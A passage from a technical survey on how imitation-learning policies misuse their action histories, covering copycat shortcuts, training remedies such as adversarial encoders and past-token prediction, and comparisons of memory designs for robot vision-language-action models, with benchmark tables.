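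In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) froze 319 episodes in which an agent had entered a wrong value in a plan, then let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. They varied the history the new agent saw but left the wrong value in the plan. With the original history, the new agent got 50% of the next entries right. When the history was rewritten to show the correct value being entered, the figure fell to 44%. A user message that identified the error and gave the correct value raised it to 66%. Because the message supplied the answer, its benefit does not come only from disclosing the error. But the rewritten history contained the same answer and still lowered accuracy, perhaps because it implied that the entry needed no more work.

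Errors in the history do not always lead to more errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) studied agents that had already recovered from one mistake. They recovered from 56.8% of their later mistakes, and from 76.0% when the later mistake was of the same type as the first. Some types of mistake may be easier to correct, so these figures do not prove that the earlier recovery helped.

### How far the two cases share a cause

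Navigation policies and language models both train on someone else's histories and then act on histories of their own. For both, researchers have improved performance by shortening the history and by training on histories that contain errors. Nam and colleagues, for example, deliberately put mistakes into the input during reinforcement learning, and their models did 43–60% better in faulty conversations than models trained without the mistakes.

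The cue in the history seems to differ, however. After a deviation in navigation, the length of the history mattered much more than its content, whereas in the running sum the length stayed the same and only the content changed the result. A language model was trained on much text by careless writers, in which one mistake makes another more likely. If it infers from its own mistakes that the writer is careless, it makes the same kind of inference that produces latching. Navigation demonstrations contain few mistakes, so a robot has much less opportunity to learn that pattern from them.

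Gumaan's results suggest another cause specific to language models, a general tendency to copy text already in the input, whether or not it is right. The clearing experiments also differ in that a lost robot can locate itself from its current camera image, while an agent that has corrupted a file may have no sign of it except in its history. None of these studies traced the behaviour to the training data, for instance by training the same network on demonstrations with histories of different lengths, or on text with the runs of mistakes removed.

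## Training methods that discourage shortcuts

Clearing a lost robot's history changes the network's input but not the network itself. Since 2019, researchers have also tried changing the training so that a shortcut lowers the loss less, or so that the information it relies on never reaches the part of the network that chooses the action.

### Searching for the true causes

De Haan and colleagues proposed a remedy in the same paper that described causal confusion. It treats every input variable as a possible cause of the expert's action. With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ possible sets of causes, and a single network learns to act under all of them. For each training example, the method draws a random string $G$ of $n$ zeros and ones. It blanks out the variables marked 0 and gives the network both the masked input and the string:

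$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_G\left[\ell\big(f(X \odot G,\, G),\, A\big)\right].$$

Here $X$ is the input, $A$ is the expert's action, $\ell$ is the usual prediction loss and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. In the car example, a string that hides the dashboard light gives a policy that has to use the pedestrian, and a string that hides the pedestrian gives one that has to use the light. The recordings cannot settle which of these policies drives well, so the method tries them out:

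1. It picks a string, runs the matching policy for a whole episode and records the total reward.
2. It fits a linear model that estimates how much each variable adds to the reward when the policy can see it.
3. It picks the next string at random, favouring variables with high estimates, and repeats.

The linear model keeps the search manageable. For the video game Pong, a separate network compressed the screen to 30 numbers, which allows more than a billion strings, but the linear model has only 30 weights to estimate.

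If no reward is available, the method can use an expert's answers instead. It runs a mixture of the policies to collect states, and the expert says which action to take in those where the policies disagree most. The method then keeps the string whose policy best matches the expert's answers.

On MountainCar and Hopper, running the policies for some tens of episodes brought the reward close to that of a clone without the misleading cue. Adversarial imitation needed about 1,500 episodes to do the same on Hopper. Questioning the expert also required fewer labels than DAgger, which needed hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper for similar rewards. But in the Atari games, questioning the expert did not work, and only running the policies helped.

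The search assumes that each variable is either a cause or not. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's three variables with a random rotation, the reward after 20 expert queries fell from −140 to −165. Camera images already mix variables in this way, because no single pixel represents a pedestrian.

### An adversary that knows the next action

In 2020, Wen and colleagues dropped the search and assumed the misleading cue was the expert's previous action. They tried to remove information about that action from the network's features using only recordings.

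The policy's encoder turns the observation history into features $e_t$, and its decoder turns those features into an action. A third network, the adversary, learns to predict the previous action $a_{t-1}$ from the features and the correct current action $a_t$, while the encoder learns to make that prediction fail.

The traffic-light recording shows why the adversary needs this extra input. The driver brakes for 250 steps and then presses the throttle for 250, so the previous action carries about 1 bit of information. An adversary given only the features would push the encoder to remove that whole bit. But the previous and current actions differ at just one step, so features that contain no information about the previous action also contain almost none about which pedal to press now.

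Once the adversary has $a_t$, the only remaining uncertainty is whether the driver has just switched, which amounts to about 0.02 bits. A copying policy's features reveal the switch, because at step 251 they still indicate "brake" although the driver is on the throttle. The features of a policy that reads the light indicate "green", which adds no information beyond $a_t$. Training therefore penalises the encoder for copying but not for reading the light.

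The full objective adds a limit on how much information the features can carry:

$$\min_{E,F}\max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}(F(e_t), a_t) + \lambda\, \text{KL}\big(p_E(e_t)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big) - \alpha\, \mathcal{L}(D(\mu_t, a_t), a_{t-1})\Big].$$

$E$, $F$ and $D$ are the encoder, decoder and adversary, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a prediction error. The encoder outputs an average $\mu_t$ and a noise level, and the decoder receives a noisy sample $e_t$. The middle term penalizes precise features. The table gives the average reward per episode on five of the six simulated robots.

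| Task | Plain two-frame clone | Adversary and noise | DAgger, 100 queries | DAgger, 1,000 queries | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1750 | 2150 | 2090 | 2240 | 2348 |
| HalfCheetah | 820 | 1250 | 1080 | 1270 | 1336 |
| Hopper | 293 | 1086 | 978 | 1120 | 1780 |
| Reacher | −64 | −54 | −52 | −15 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 592 | 1296 | 701 | 2170 | 2428 |

On Humanoid, the reward rose only from 565 to 671, while the expert scored 4963. The causal search of de Haan and colleagues scored 145 on Hopper, less than plain behavioral cloning. Wen and colleagues say this is because the search failed to separate the robots' many inputs into clean variables.

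On Hopper, leaving out the adversary's extra input cut the reward from 1086 to 322, but on Walker2d it made no difference. On HalfCheetah, the noise without the adversary gave as high a reward as the full method, so on some tasks almost any pressure to pass on less information seems to help. With camera images, the researchers found no significant improvement.

### More weight where the action changes

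The next method, from 2021, does work with images and leaves the policy network unchanged. Wen and colleagues first trained a small network $\psi$ to predict the expert's next action from past actions alone. Its squared error at each frame shows how badly copying would do there:

$$\text{APE}_t = \big(\psi(a_{t-1}, a_{t-2}, \dots) - a_t\big)^2.$$

The policy then trains on the usual loss, with each frame weighted by a function of this error:

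$$\min_\theta \sum_t f(\text{APE}_t)\,\big(\pi_\theta(o_t, o_{t-1}, \dots) - a_t\big)^2.$$

The simplest choice of $f$ gives the frames with the largest errors a fixed weight $W$ and all others a weight of 1. In the traffic-light recording, copying is wrong only at the switch, so its total loss is $W$. The policy that reads the light gets ten ordinary frames wrong, so its loss is 10. When $W$ is above 10, training favors reading the light instead of copying.

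In dense traffic in CARLA, the weighting raised the history policy's share of completed episodes from 33.0% to 43.4%, which only matched the single-frame policy. Without the car's speed as an input, when history was more useful, the weighting raised the share from 25.7% to 36.8%. The adversary improved on the plain history policy by less than three percentage points with speed as an input and less than two without it.

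It matters which frames get the extra weight. Policies trained with boosting, a standard technique that trains repeatedly and gives more weight to the policy's own errors, completed 3.0% of episodes when given speed as an input. Setting $W$ too high also hurts performance, and some policies trained with large weights could not keep to their lane. Mislabelled frames are another risk, because the small network predicts them badly and they therefore get a high weight.

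Without the speed input, the weighted policy had a lower average error than plain cloning even when the error counted every frame equally, including on the training data. Plain cloning is trained to minimise exactly that error, so its training had missed a better solution. In this case, plain cloning learned to copy because copying was easy for training to reach, even though another solution fit the recordings better.

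### Predicting the change in the action

In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) designed a network to try to block the shortcut. One stream receives the whole history and learns to predict the change in the expert's action, $a_t - a_{t-1}$. A second stream receives the current image and the first stream's features, and predicts the action itself.

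The change in action is a useful training target because it is usually zero, and a zero does not indicate which pedal the driver is pressing. To predict the change, the history stream must learn what makes drivers change their actions. The second stream's errors do not flow back into the history stream, so they cannot train it to supply the previous action.

Formally, the features $m_t$ should be informative about the current action for someone who already has the previous one. If $r_t = a_t - a_{t-1}$, then

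$$I(m_t; a_t \mid a_{t-1}) \;\ge\; H(r_t \mid a_{t-1}) - H(r_t \mid m_t).$$

Training cannot affect the first term on the right. The second term shrinks as the features predict the change better, which raises the lower bound. The bound does not guarantee that the features exclude all information about the previous action, and Chuang and colleagues accept that some may remain.

They compared the methods in CARLA without the speed input. The table gives the number of episodes completed in dense traffic.

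| Method | Training town and weather | New weather | New town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single frame | 13.1 | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| Plain history | 34.1 | 6.0 | 15.3 |
| Adversary | 31.2 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| Weighting by action changes | 41.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
| Predicting the change | 52.0 | 19.0 | 25.7 |
| DAgger, 150,000 queries | 42.7 | 14.7 | 12.0 |

They also replaced the past frames with copies of the current one while the car was moving, which made the car appear to be standing still. The plain history policy then stopped in 40.9% of cases, the weighted policy in 23.0% and the new policy in 16.2%.

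The gain is better established than its explanation. When the researchers trained the history stream to predict the previous action, which it was meant to leave out, the policy still completed 47.0 episodes. Most of the improvement over 34.1 may therefore come from using two separate streams, which gives the current image its own path to the controls. The remaining improvement of five episodes is about as large as the variation between training runs.

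### A penalty on leaked actions

In 2023, Seo, Hwang and colleagues, in *Regularized Behavior Cloning for Blocking the Leakage of Past Action Information*, put the aim of the adversary into a precise form. The imitator's action $a^I_t$ should be independent of the expert's previous action once the expert's current action is known:

$$a^I_t \perp a^E_{t-1} \mid a^E_t.$$

If the features $\varphi_t$ satisfy this condition, so does any action computed from them. The training loss is therefore the cloning loss plus a penalty for dependence:

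$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}} + \alpha\,\text{HSCIC}(\varphi_t,\, a^E_{t-1} \mid a^E_t).$$

HSCIC measures statistical dependence. It compares the joint distribution of the features and the previous action with the one they would have if they were unrelated. Under suitable conditions, it is zero only when they are independent.

Seo and colleagues prove that the 2020 adversarial method has the same aim as their HSCIC penalty, but the two methods measure the leak differently. A weak adversary underestimates the leak, so the encoder may fool it without removing the information. The adversary must also keep retraining as the encoder changes, which can make training unstable. HSCIC is computed directly from a batch of examples and needs no second network. Seo and colleagues report that their penalty did significantly better than earlier methods on standard control benchmarks.

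However, both methods can penalise a correct imitation. Suppose an operator moves a joystick smoothly, so that each action is 0.9 times the last one plus a small random correction. The best possible prediction is $0.9\,a_{t-1}$. This reveals the previous action exactly, even given the current one, so the penalty pushes the policy away from the right answer. The problem does not arise when the expert responds to the visible state without randomness, because a perfect imitation then outputs $a_t$ itself and reveals nothing more about the previous action. The experts in the MuJoCo tests were close to this, but human operators often are not.

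### Predicting past actions on purpose

Torne and colleagues took the opposite course in 2025. Their method, past-token prediction, trains a policy to output the actions of the past $k$ steps along with the next $h$:

$$(\hat a_{t-k}, \dots, \hat a_{t+h}) = \pi_\theta(o_{t-k}, \dots, o_t).$$

The loss covers the whole sequence, but the robot executes only the future part. To achieve a low loss on the past part, the network has to keep the information that the adversary was built to remove.

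The two methods corrected opposite errors. Torne and colleagues found that policies that output a single action depended on their past actions more than the expert did, while diffusion policies depended on them far less. Making a diffusion policy predict more past actions brought this dependence closer to the expert's. Predicting eight closed part of the gap, and predicting all 16 closed nearly all of it. A policy that copies its past actions too much needs less information about them, and one that loses track of its plan needs more, so the same training change could help one and harm the other.

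Training on long image histories takes a lot of memory, and Torne and colleagues divided it into three stages:

1. They trained an image encoder as part of a policy with a short history and a long prediction horizon.
2. They froze the encoder and stored its features for every recorded frame.
3. They trained the part that outputs actions on long histories of these stored features, with past-token prediction.

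This matched the success rate of ordinary training in a fifth of the time. On two simulated tasks that require memory, the policy succeeded almost every time, while policies without history or without past-token prediction succeeded less than 30% of the time. On four real-robot tasks, it succeeded 70% of the time on average, compared with 15% for a policy without history. A policy with history but no past-token prediction had a success rate close to zero on three of the four.

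The predictions of past actions also allow a check while the robot is working. The policy samples several candidate sequences, each containing past and future actions. It compares the past actions in each candidate with those the robot actually took, then executes the future actions from the closest match. Sampling five candidates instead of one raised success by about 5% on three hard tasks. Agarwal and colleagues, however, found no significant benefit. Their policies succeeded in 176 of 200 trials with the check and 175 without it on the square task, and in 190 with it and 188 without it on push-T, though these high success rates left little room for improvement.

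Sobol Mark and colleagues tested past-token prediction on their own robots and got mixed results. It raised the success rate from 5% to 40% when the robot had to swap two mugs, and from 21% to 52% of the available score on a stacking puzzle. It made little difference to the marshmallow task (25% and 35%) and none to the drawer search, where both versions always failed.

They argue that the method helps when past actions reveal how far the task has progressed. For example, a robot that has carried a mug to the machine has moved differently from one that has not. But a robot pulls away from a drawer in the same way whether the drawer was empty or the robot failed to grasp the key. In the simulated lemon task, past actions also reflect which lemons the operator happened to pick, and learning to predict those actions may encourage overfitting.

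Agarwal and colleagues raise a different doubt about past-action prediction, which was already part of the original diffusion policy code. All their ordinary long-context policies used it, including those that did badly. Switching it off made long-context policies perform worse on two tasks with the usual amount of data, but made little difference with half as much data. They suspected that another part of the recipe was responsible for some of the benefit.

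### The frozen encoder

Torne and colleagues froze the image encoder to save memory and time. In their tests, a frozen encoder trained without past-token prediction did as well as one trained with it, as long as the part of the policy that produces actions still had to predict past actions.

Sobol Mark and colleagues found that freezing the encoder hurts a history policy's performance. On the seven-digit password task, the policy typed 55.5% of the digits correctly when its encoder kept learning and 43.5% when it was frozen. They conclude that the network has to extract different information from old frames than from the current one.

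Agarwal and colleagues found that policies trained with past-action prediction did better on push-T and the square task when their encoder was frozen than when it kept training. This was true with both half and all of the usual data. The exception was the push-and-return task.

Differences between these experiments could explain the disagreement. In the password test, the frozen encoder came from a policy that used only the current image, and the policy built on it did not predict past actions. In the other two studies, the encoders came from policies with short histories, and freezing worked well in policies that predicted past actions. When Torne and colleagues kept a frozen encoder but no longer required the action-producing part to predict past actions, the policy did significantly worse. Freezing also leaves fewer parameters to overfit, which helps more with the 50 to 160 demonstrations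 in the MIT study by Agarwal and colleagues than with the 600 in the password task.

The kind of task may matter too. Push-T and the square task hardly need memory, so an encoder trained on short histories has already learned what they require. Freezing the encoder hurt or failed to help on the password task and push-and-return, which do need memory. But the frozen encoders of Torne and colleagues worked well on tasks that depend on memory, so the kind of task cannot be the whole explanation. A fair test would compare all four combinations of freezing and past-action prediction on the same memory task.

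### Training at many context lengths

Agarwal and colleagues' own method changes neither the network nor the type of loss. They suspected that long-context policies overfit when demonstrations are scarce, which short-context policies did not seem to do. Their variable history training therefore mixes the two within one policy. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a context length $m$ between a chosen minimum and the full length.
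2. Take an example from the demonstrations and keep only its last $m$ observations.
3. Have the policy predict the coming actions and some of the past actions within those $m$ steps.
4. Update the network to reduce the error.

When $m = 1$, the example contains no history to misuse, so the network has to learn what it can from the current image. It learns what the past adds by training on the longer examples. Past-motion dropout in driving is similar, but this method always keeps an unbroken run of recent frames and removes only the older ones.

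The lengths follow one of two schedules. Random sprinkle uses the full length 80% of the time and a random shorter one otherwise. The progressive schedule starts with only the shortest length, adds longer ones one at a time over the first half of training, and then switches to random sprinkle. It worked better when data were too scarce for ordinary long-context training, and it worked best when the policy had to predict only a few past actions. With enough data, random sprinkle and predicting a full set of past actions worked better.

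With half the usual number of demonstrations, the method achieved 1.25 to 2 times the success of the best policy trained at a single long context on push-T, square and push-and-return. It matched the best short-context policies, though this is a modest standard on push-and-return, where a short-context policy can only guess where the block belongs. With the usual number of demonstrations, the method did not reduce success.

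Each of these figures comes from one training run, and the researchers chose the better schedule after seeing the results. A team with a new task would have to find out which schedule works better for that task, although either appears safer than training at the longest context from the start.

### Can these methods work without interaction?

Most of these methods use only recordings. Swamy and colleagues had argued that interacting with the environment is both necessary and sufficient to stop a learner from repeating itself. Seo and colleagues cite this objection and reply that interaction is often too dangerous or expensive.

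The objection is too strong for the traffic light example, because extra weight on one recorded frame is enough to make copying the worse solution. The CARLA results support this, since two of the offline methods matched or beat DAgger, which used 150,000 expert labels. However, DAgger's guarantee holds only after enough rounds, and those labels were a small addition to 100 hours of recordings. On Walker2d, DAgger performed far better than the adversarial method with 1,000 queries.

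Removing the previous action from the features would not fix latching. In the five-armed bandit, the expert repeats a failed pull in 77.5% of cases, while a learner that does not know the right arm should do so in 15%. Without the previous action, the learner would do worse, because it could not tell which arm the negative feedback referred to.

Giving extra weight to the frames where the expert switches arms would at least change the policy in the right direction, but each switch would have to count about 20 times to bring 77.5% down to 15%. After a successful pull, the right weight is about 15, and longer histories need other values. Calculating these weights requires knowing how reliable the feedback is for each arm, which generally can't be determined from the recordings. Seo and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the history contains everything about the state that the expert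 used.

Missing histories set another limit, because a loss computed on the demonstrations gives no direct training for recoveries that none of them shows.

Even the offline methods tend to rely on some interaction in practice. Someone has to choose the adversary's strength, the weight $W$ or the schedule of context lengths, and error on held-out recordings is a poor guide to these choices because a shortcut lowers it. With the speed input in CARLA, the weighted policy drove better than plain cloning but had a slightly higher held-out error, so choosing by that error would have meant rejecting it. Wen and colleagues searched for a weighting that produced the driving they wanted, and Agarwal and colleagues selected their checkpoints by success in rollouts. This kind of tuning requires running unfinished policies, though an expert doesn't have to label their actions.

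## Recurrent state, full context, keyframes and written notes compared

Suppose a robot carrying plates passes a mug on a shelf and needs the mug ten minutes later. Whether it remembers where the mug stood depends on what its memory kept at the time, before anything indicated that the mug would matter. *SimpleMemVLA* (Yin, Xu et al., 2026) calls this problem write-time commitment. A recurrent network faces it at every step, because each update of its hidden state may overwrite the mug's location. A policy with stored frames can look for the mug when needed, as long as the right frame is still in its context. A keyframe memory contains the mug only if a separate rule selected that frame, and a written note contains it only if a model mentioned it.

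Committing late also carries a risk, because a policy that keeps everything keeps its own hesitations and failed grasps too, and has to find the relevant moment among many that could mislead it. Robot memories balance this risk against the risk of committing early in different ways. Most of the recent ones belong to vision-language-action models, which are robot policies built by adding an action output to a pretrained vision-language model.

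### A state that changes at every step

ReMem-VLA is a recurrent design from Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Vision-Language-Action Model with Memory via Dual-Level Recurrent Queries*. Its memory consists of 128 lists of numbers, called queries, that the network passes on to itself. Half of them change at every frame and half at every 30th frame. An update and the action that goes with it work as follows:

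1. A frozen vision-language model receives the current images, the instruction and the stored queries $Q_t$.
2. It outputs a new version of the queries, $\tilde Q_t$, which includes information from the current frame.
3. A smaller trainable network combines the queries with features of the current images and predicts the next 30 actions.
4. The system averages the new and old queries to get the next state, $Q_{t+1} = \beta\,\tilde Q_t + (1-\beta)\,Q_t$.

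The best of six tested values for $\beta$ was 0.5. At that value, half of the old content remains after one update and about 0.1% after ten. Ten updates take ten frames for the fast queries and 300 frames for the slow ones, which is about the length of an episode in most of the simulated tests. Information can last longer only if the network copies it from the old queries into each new version.

ReMem-VLA succeeded in 94.5% of trials on average across four simulated tasks, one of which was to move a block to the centre, press a button and then put the block back where it started. Average success was 17.8% without recurrent queries, 87.8% with only fast queries and 84.5% with only slow ones. Combining the two speeds helped most on a task of more than 600 frames, where success was 86%, compared with 70% or 71% for either speed alone. On four real-robot tasks, including watering a flower for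 six seconds and adding exactly two spoons of rice to a pot, ReMem-VLA averaged 82.5%, while $\pi_{0.5}$, an existing policy without memory, averaged 11%.

Li and colleagues updated the policy's memory with a fixed average. When they replaced the average with a small trainable network, or let the vision-language model itself change during training, the policy lost almost all of its memory. This is probably because their training never sent errors back through more than one time step. Such training can't teach an update to preserve something that matters 200 steps later, whereas a fixed average carries old content forward without having to learn to. The result therefore applies to updates trained over very short spans, not to trainable updates in general. Robomimic's recurrent policy was similarly trained on brief excerpts.

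The recurrent state was worst at keeping visual detail. The robot succeeded 34% of the time when it had to put back whichever fruit had been on a plate at the start. Success rose to 82% when training also required the network to reconstruct an earlier image. The episode's first frame worked especially well as the target. That frame showed the fruit on the plate, so the designers had in effect chosen in advance what the state should keep.

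### Stored video, searched at the moment of action

Yin and colleagues argue that compressing the past is often unnecessary. Pretrained vision-language models can already process long videos, and a minute of robot video at two frames per second takes up only about 5,600 of the 262,000 tokens (units of input) that their model accepts. Their policy, SimpleMemVLA, has no separate memory module:

1. The system samples frames from the last 60 seconds of one camera and labels them with their times.
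2. The vision-language model receives this video, the current images from the robot's wrist cameras and the instruction.
3. It writes one sentence describing the current subtask, such as picking up a cube for the fourth time.
4. An action network receives the model's internal features for that sentence, together with the robot's joint positions, and predicts the next 30 actions. It receives no images.

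While the robot carries out one chunk, the system processes the frames it already has. A decision then takes 0.68 seconds, compared with about 0.65 seconds for the same model with a single frame.

The features behind the sentence affect the robot's choice of target more than the words do, even though the sentence looks like a written note. When the researchers deleted the word that named the target, the robot still went to the right one. When they swapped in the features from a sentence about a different target, the robot mostly followed them.

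The policy used the content of its video history, whereas the lost navigation robots responded mostly to the length of theirs. When the researchers hid one completed pick from the history, the policy counted one pick fewer and made an extra one. Hiding a similar stretch of video without a pick made no difference. In another task, they replaced footage of a red block disappearing under one cover with footage of it going under a different cover, and the robot chose the cover shown in the new footage.

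Full context still requires committing to a window length and a frame rate. In one task that depended on an event about 25 seconds in the past, the policy succeeded with a 30-second window and failed with a 15-second one. The researchers used what they knew about the tasks to set both values separately for each benchmark, from 3 seconds at 20 frames per second to 126 seconds at one frame per second. The standard 60-second window would no longer include the frames showing the mug on the shelf.

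### Keyframes chosen by a rule

Sobol Mark and colleagues reduce the history to the few frames that show a chosen event, such as the opening of a drawer. On a real robot, their system, BPP (Big Picture Policies), works like this:

1. Once a second, the system sends the current wrist-camera image and the previous one to a vision-language model, Gemini 3 Pro, and asks whether the event has happened.
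2. When the answer changes from no to yes, it stores that frame. Further yes answers in a row count as the same event.
3. The policy receives the current observation and the stored frames, and predicts the next 50 actions.

Gemini takes three to five seconds to answer, so keyframes arrive late. The researchers prepared the policy for this delay by withholding every keyframe less than three seconds old during training.

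The method reduces the number of histories the policy has to learn. Ten attempted grasps can produce 1,024 patterns of success and failure, but a memory that stores a frame only after each success holds between 0 and 10 frames. A robot that misses the sugar four times before its first spoonful has the same stored history as one that gets a spoonful on the first try. The table gives percentage scores on four real-robot tasks.

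| Task | Keyframes | Past-token prediction | Plain history | Current observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marshmallows | 65 | 35 | 25 | 40 |
| Mug replacement | 60 | 40 | 5 | 0 |
| Stacking puzzle | 56 | 52 | 21 | 6.5 |
| Drawer search | 33.3 | 0 | 0 | 11.1 |
| Average | 53.6 | 31.8 | 12.8 | 14.4 |

Keyframes did best on every task, though only narrowly on the stacking puzzle. Most of the remaining failures involved situations missing from the demonstrations, such as a key dropped inside a drawer. Detection errors were rarer, but when Gemini misclassified an empty-handed drop as a scoop of marshmallows, the robot pressed the finish button too early.

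To measure how much imperfect detection hurts the mug policy, the researchers gave it a perfect keyframe, the first image of the episode, which shows which mug started in the machine. Success rose from 60% to 70%. This ten-point gap includes the effect of Gemini's delay, which matters in this task because the robot sometimes has to decide soon after the key event. They did not run this test on the other three real tasks. On the mug task, plain history caught up with keyframes once it had enough demonstrations, so part of the benefit of keyframes is that the policy needs fewer demonstrations.

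The method's weakness is that a person has to know beforehand which events will matter. That was easy for the tasks in the table. It is harder to think of a criterion that would have stored the mug on the shelf without storing almost everything else.

### A gate that opens the memory when needed

*Gated Memory Policy* keeps past images and actions in storage and selects the moments at which the policy may use them. A small network, the gate, receives the current image and joint positions and outputs 1 or 0. At 1, the policy can attend to its history, and at 0 it acts on the current observation alone. The gate learns from the demonstrations:

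1. The researchers set some demonstrations aside and train two policies on the rest, one with history and one without.
2. They compare the two policies' prediction errors at every step of the held-out demonstrations.
3. Where history makes the error significantly smaller, they label the step as needing memory.
4. They train the gate to predict these labels, freeze it, and train the final policy on all the data.

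Training the gate together with the policy did not work. History lowers the training error almost everywhere, so the gate tended to stay open. Penalizing an open gate could close it even on tasks that needed memory.

With labels from held-out data, the gate stayed closed 73% of the time on a task that required remembering a colour and 58% of the time on one that required judging friction. When the gate was open, the policy could find single moments far in the past. In one version of the colour task, the robot had to wait up to ten minutes, and a policy with 6,000 stored frames succeeded in 99% of trials after learning from 500 demonstrations.

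However, the labels may be misleading, because copying the previous action also lowers the error on held-out demonstrations. In the driving tests of Wen and colleagues, history improved prediction on ordinary frames and worsened it where the expert's action changed, so a gate trained this way could open at the wrong moments. This evidently didn't happen on the robomimic tasks, since the gate was almost always closed, but it could still happen with demonstrations in which copying lowers the error more.

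### Recent video and written summaries

In the MEM system of Torne and colleagues, a high-level policy keeps written notes and a low-level policy receives recent video. A special encoder reduces the computation needed to process the video. In every fourth layer, each image patch also attends to the same patch in earlier frames. The encoder then passes on only the current frame's features, which now include information from the earlier frames, so the rest of the network processes no more input than it would for a single image.

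The high-level policy learned to write notes from summaries generated by a language model. The language model received the list of subtasks in each recorded episode, marked as successes or failures, and was asked to summarise what still mattered. Three bowls of different colours in a cabinet became "three bowls". This again discards information, in this case the colours, for good before anyone knows whether it will matter.

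Video memory and written notes helped the robot in different ways in tests such as cleaning a kitchen. Without the video, the robot could lose track of how long it had been washing a plate and get stuck on that step. Without the notes, it could not keep track of completed steps or remember to close doors it had opened.

Shortening the notes also improved the policy, which performed considerably worse with a plain list of all past subtasks. In the demonstrations, "pick up bowl" usually appeared once before the robot moved on, but a robot that keeps missing the bowl adds the same line to the list several times in a row. The shortened notes stay unchanged until the robot has the bowl, so the high-level policy does not receive unfamiliar text. Keyframes have the same advantage over plain history, which suggests that discarding failed attempts can matter more than saving space.

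### Comparisons on the same base model

These systems use different robots, tasks and networks, so their published scores say little about which kind of memory is best. Dai, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboMME*, addressed this with 16 simulated tasks, 100 demonstrations of each, and 14 memory variants built on the same model, $\pi_{0.5}$. The tasks fall into four groups:

- **Counting:** for example, putting a given number of cubes into a bin.
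- **Permanence:** finding a cube after containers have covered it and perhaps swapped places.
- **Reference:** for example, picking up the cubes that were briefly highlighted earlier.
- **Imitation:** reproducing a movement shown in a video.

Yin and colleagues later ran a similar comparison on their own base model, Qwen3.5-4B. They kept the training data, action network and subtask labels the same and changed only how the model received the history. The table gives success rates in per cent. For the recurrent and sampled-frame designs on $\pi_{0.5}$, it shows a variant with the best average.

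| Base model | Memory | Counting | Permanence | Reference | Imitation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | none | 28.8 | 17.0 | 17.2 | 8.8 | 17.9 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | recurrent state | 36.1 | 21.4 | 22.0 | 9.7 | 22.3 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | written subgoals with coordinates | 38.0 | 39.3 | 31.6 | 21.9 | 32.7 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | sampled frames | 65.2 | 25.1 | 36.3 | 51.4 | 44.5 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | perfect subgoals with coordinates | 83.9 | 93.3 | 95.2 | 64.0 | 84.1 |
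| Qwen3.5-4B | recurrent state | 31.0 | 24.0 | 17.5 | 10.0 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | history compressed to 64 tokens | 46.0 | 13.5 | 12.5 | 18.5 | 22.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | eight frames without order or times | 46.5 | 42.0 | 13.5 | 24.0 | 31.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | full video | 91.5 | 96.0 | 82.5 | 83.0 | 88.3 |

Full video scored highest in every task group except reference, where perfect subgoals led, and it came close to the 90.5% that people achieved. Among the earlier systems, sampled frames were best at counting and imitation. MemER, which selects keyframes and writes subgoals, was best at permanence (53.2%) and reference (38.0%).

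Dai and colleagues conclude that written subgoals excel at counting and frames at tasks that depend on timing or movement. The group averages support the claim about counting only when the subgoals are perfect. When a model wrote the subgoals, sampled frames did much better at counting. Even with perfect subgoals, policies succeeded in only 21.6% of permanence tasks without image coordinates, compared with 93.3% with them. A phrase like "pick up the container" does not identify the right container.

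How a memory connects to the network can matter as much as what it contains. Policies using the same sampled frames averaged 30.7% when the frames were added to the ordinary input, 36.3% when a separate part of the network processed them, and 44.5% when they were used to adjust the internal values of the part that produces actions.

Yin and colleagues attribute the success of full video to not having to commit at write time to what is recorded. They point out that even perfect subgoals averaged only 84.1%. But replacing model-written subgoals with perfect ones added about 51 points, and switching from those to full video added about four more, though with a different base model. Most of the shortfall with written subgoals therefore came from errors in them, and much less came from committing to them early.

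The alternatives SimpleMemVLA was compared with on the same base model were also fairly weak. The eight frames were sampled at regular intervals, not chosen for relevance, and the model wasn't given their order or times. SimpleMemVLA failed on two tasks when the researchers shuffled its frames, so the missing order may explain much of the gap. The recurrent version had only 16 tokens of state and was trained on sequences of four decisions. On other tasks, ReMem-VLA did well with a larger state and a fixed update. The comparison is good evidence that a pretrained video model can use a minute of ordered video, but weaker evidence that a recurrent or selective memory could not do the same.

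The compressed history did almost as well as full video on one task, which required swinging a cube back and forth a set number of times (92% versus 96%). A count fits into 64 tokens much more easily than scene details the robot may need later.

Full video did worse than other kinds of memory on some tasks. On the "transferring" tasks of RoboMemArena, another benchmark, it completed 35.8%, while the best sampled-frame policy completed 63.8%. On MIKASA-Robo, SimpleMemVLA averaged 74.0% and the gated policy, trained separately for each task, averaged 67.8%. SimpleMemVLA's lead came entirely from one task, remembering one colour out of nine, where it scored 59% and the gated policy scored 17%. On the other four tasks, the gated policy averaged 80.5% and SimpleMemVLA 77.8%.

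Torne and colleagues compared several kinds of short-term memory on the same base model, their own $\pi_{0.6}$. Without memory, the robot guessed which of four drawers held an object and was right 25% of the time. With all past frames averaged into one token, it could count scoops of coffee but often could not recall where several mugs had stood. A history of joint positions helped only when the robot's own movements revealed the answer. Their video encoder was the only design that did well on all the memory tasks.

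### Training a policy to find the relevant moment

A policy with access to its whole past can still look at the wrong part of it. In *Workspace Models*, the success of a full-history policy seemed to level off as demonstrations were added, so more data alone may not teach a network what to look for. Shah, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval in Visuomotor Policies for Long-Horizon Robot Control*, give the network a second task that might. Their system, HALO, learns to answer questions about the demonstrations while it learns to imitate them:

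1. Vision models turn each demonstration into a text that lists the objects, their locations and the robot's activities.
2. A language model writes questions and answers relevant to the task, such as how many pieces of bread are in the oven. Checks then remove about 20% of them.
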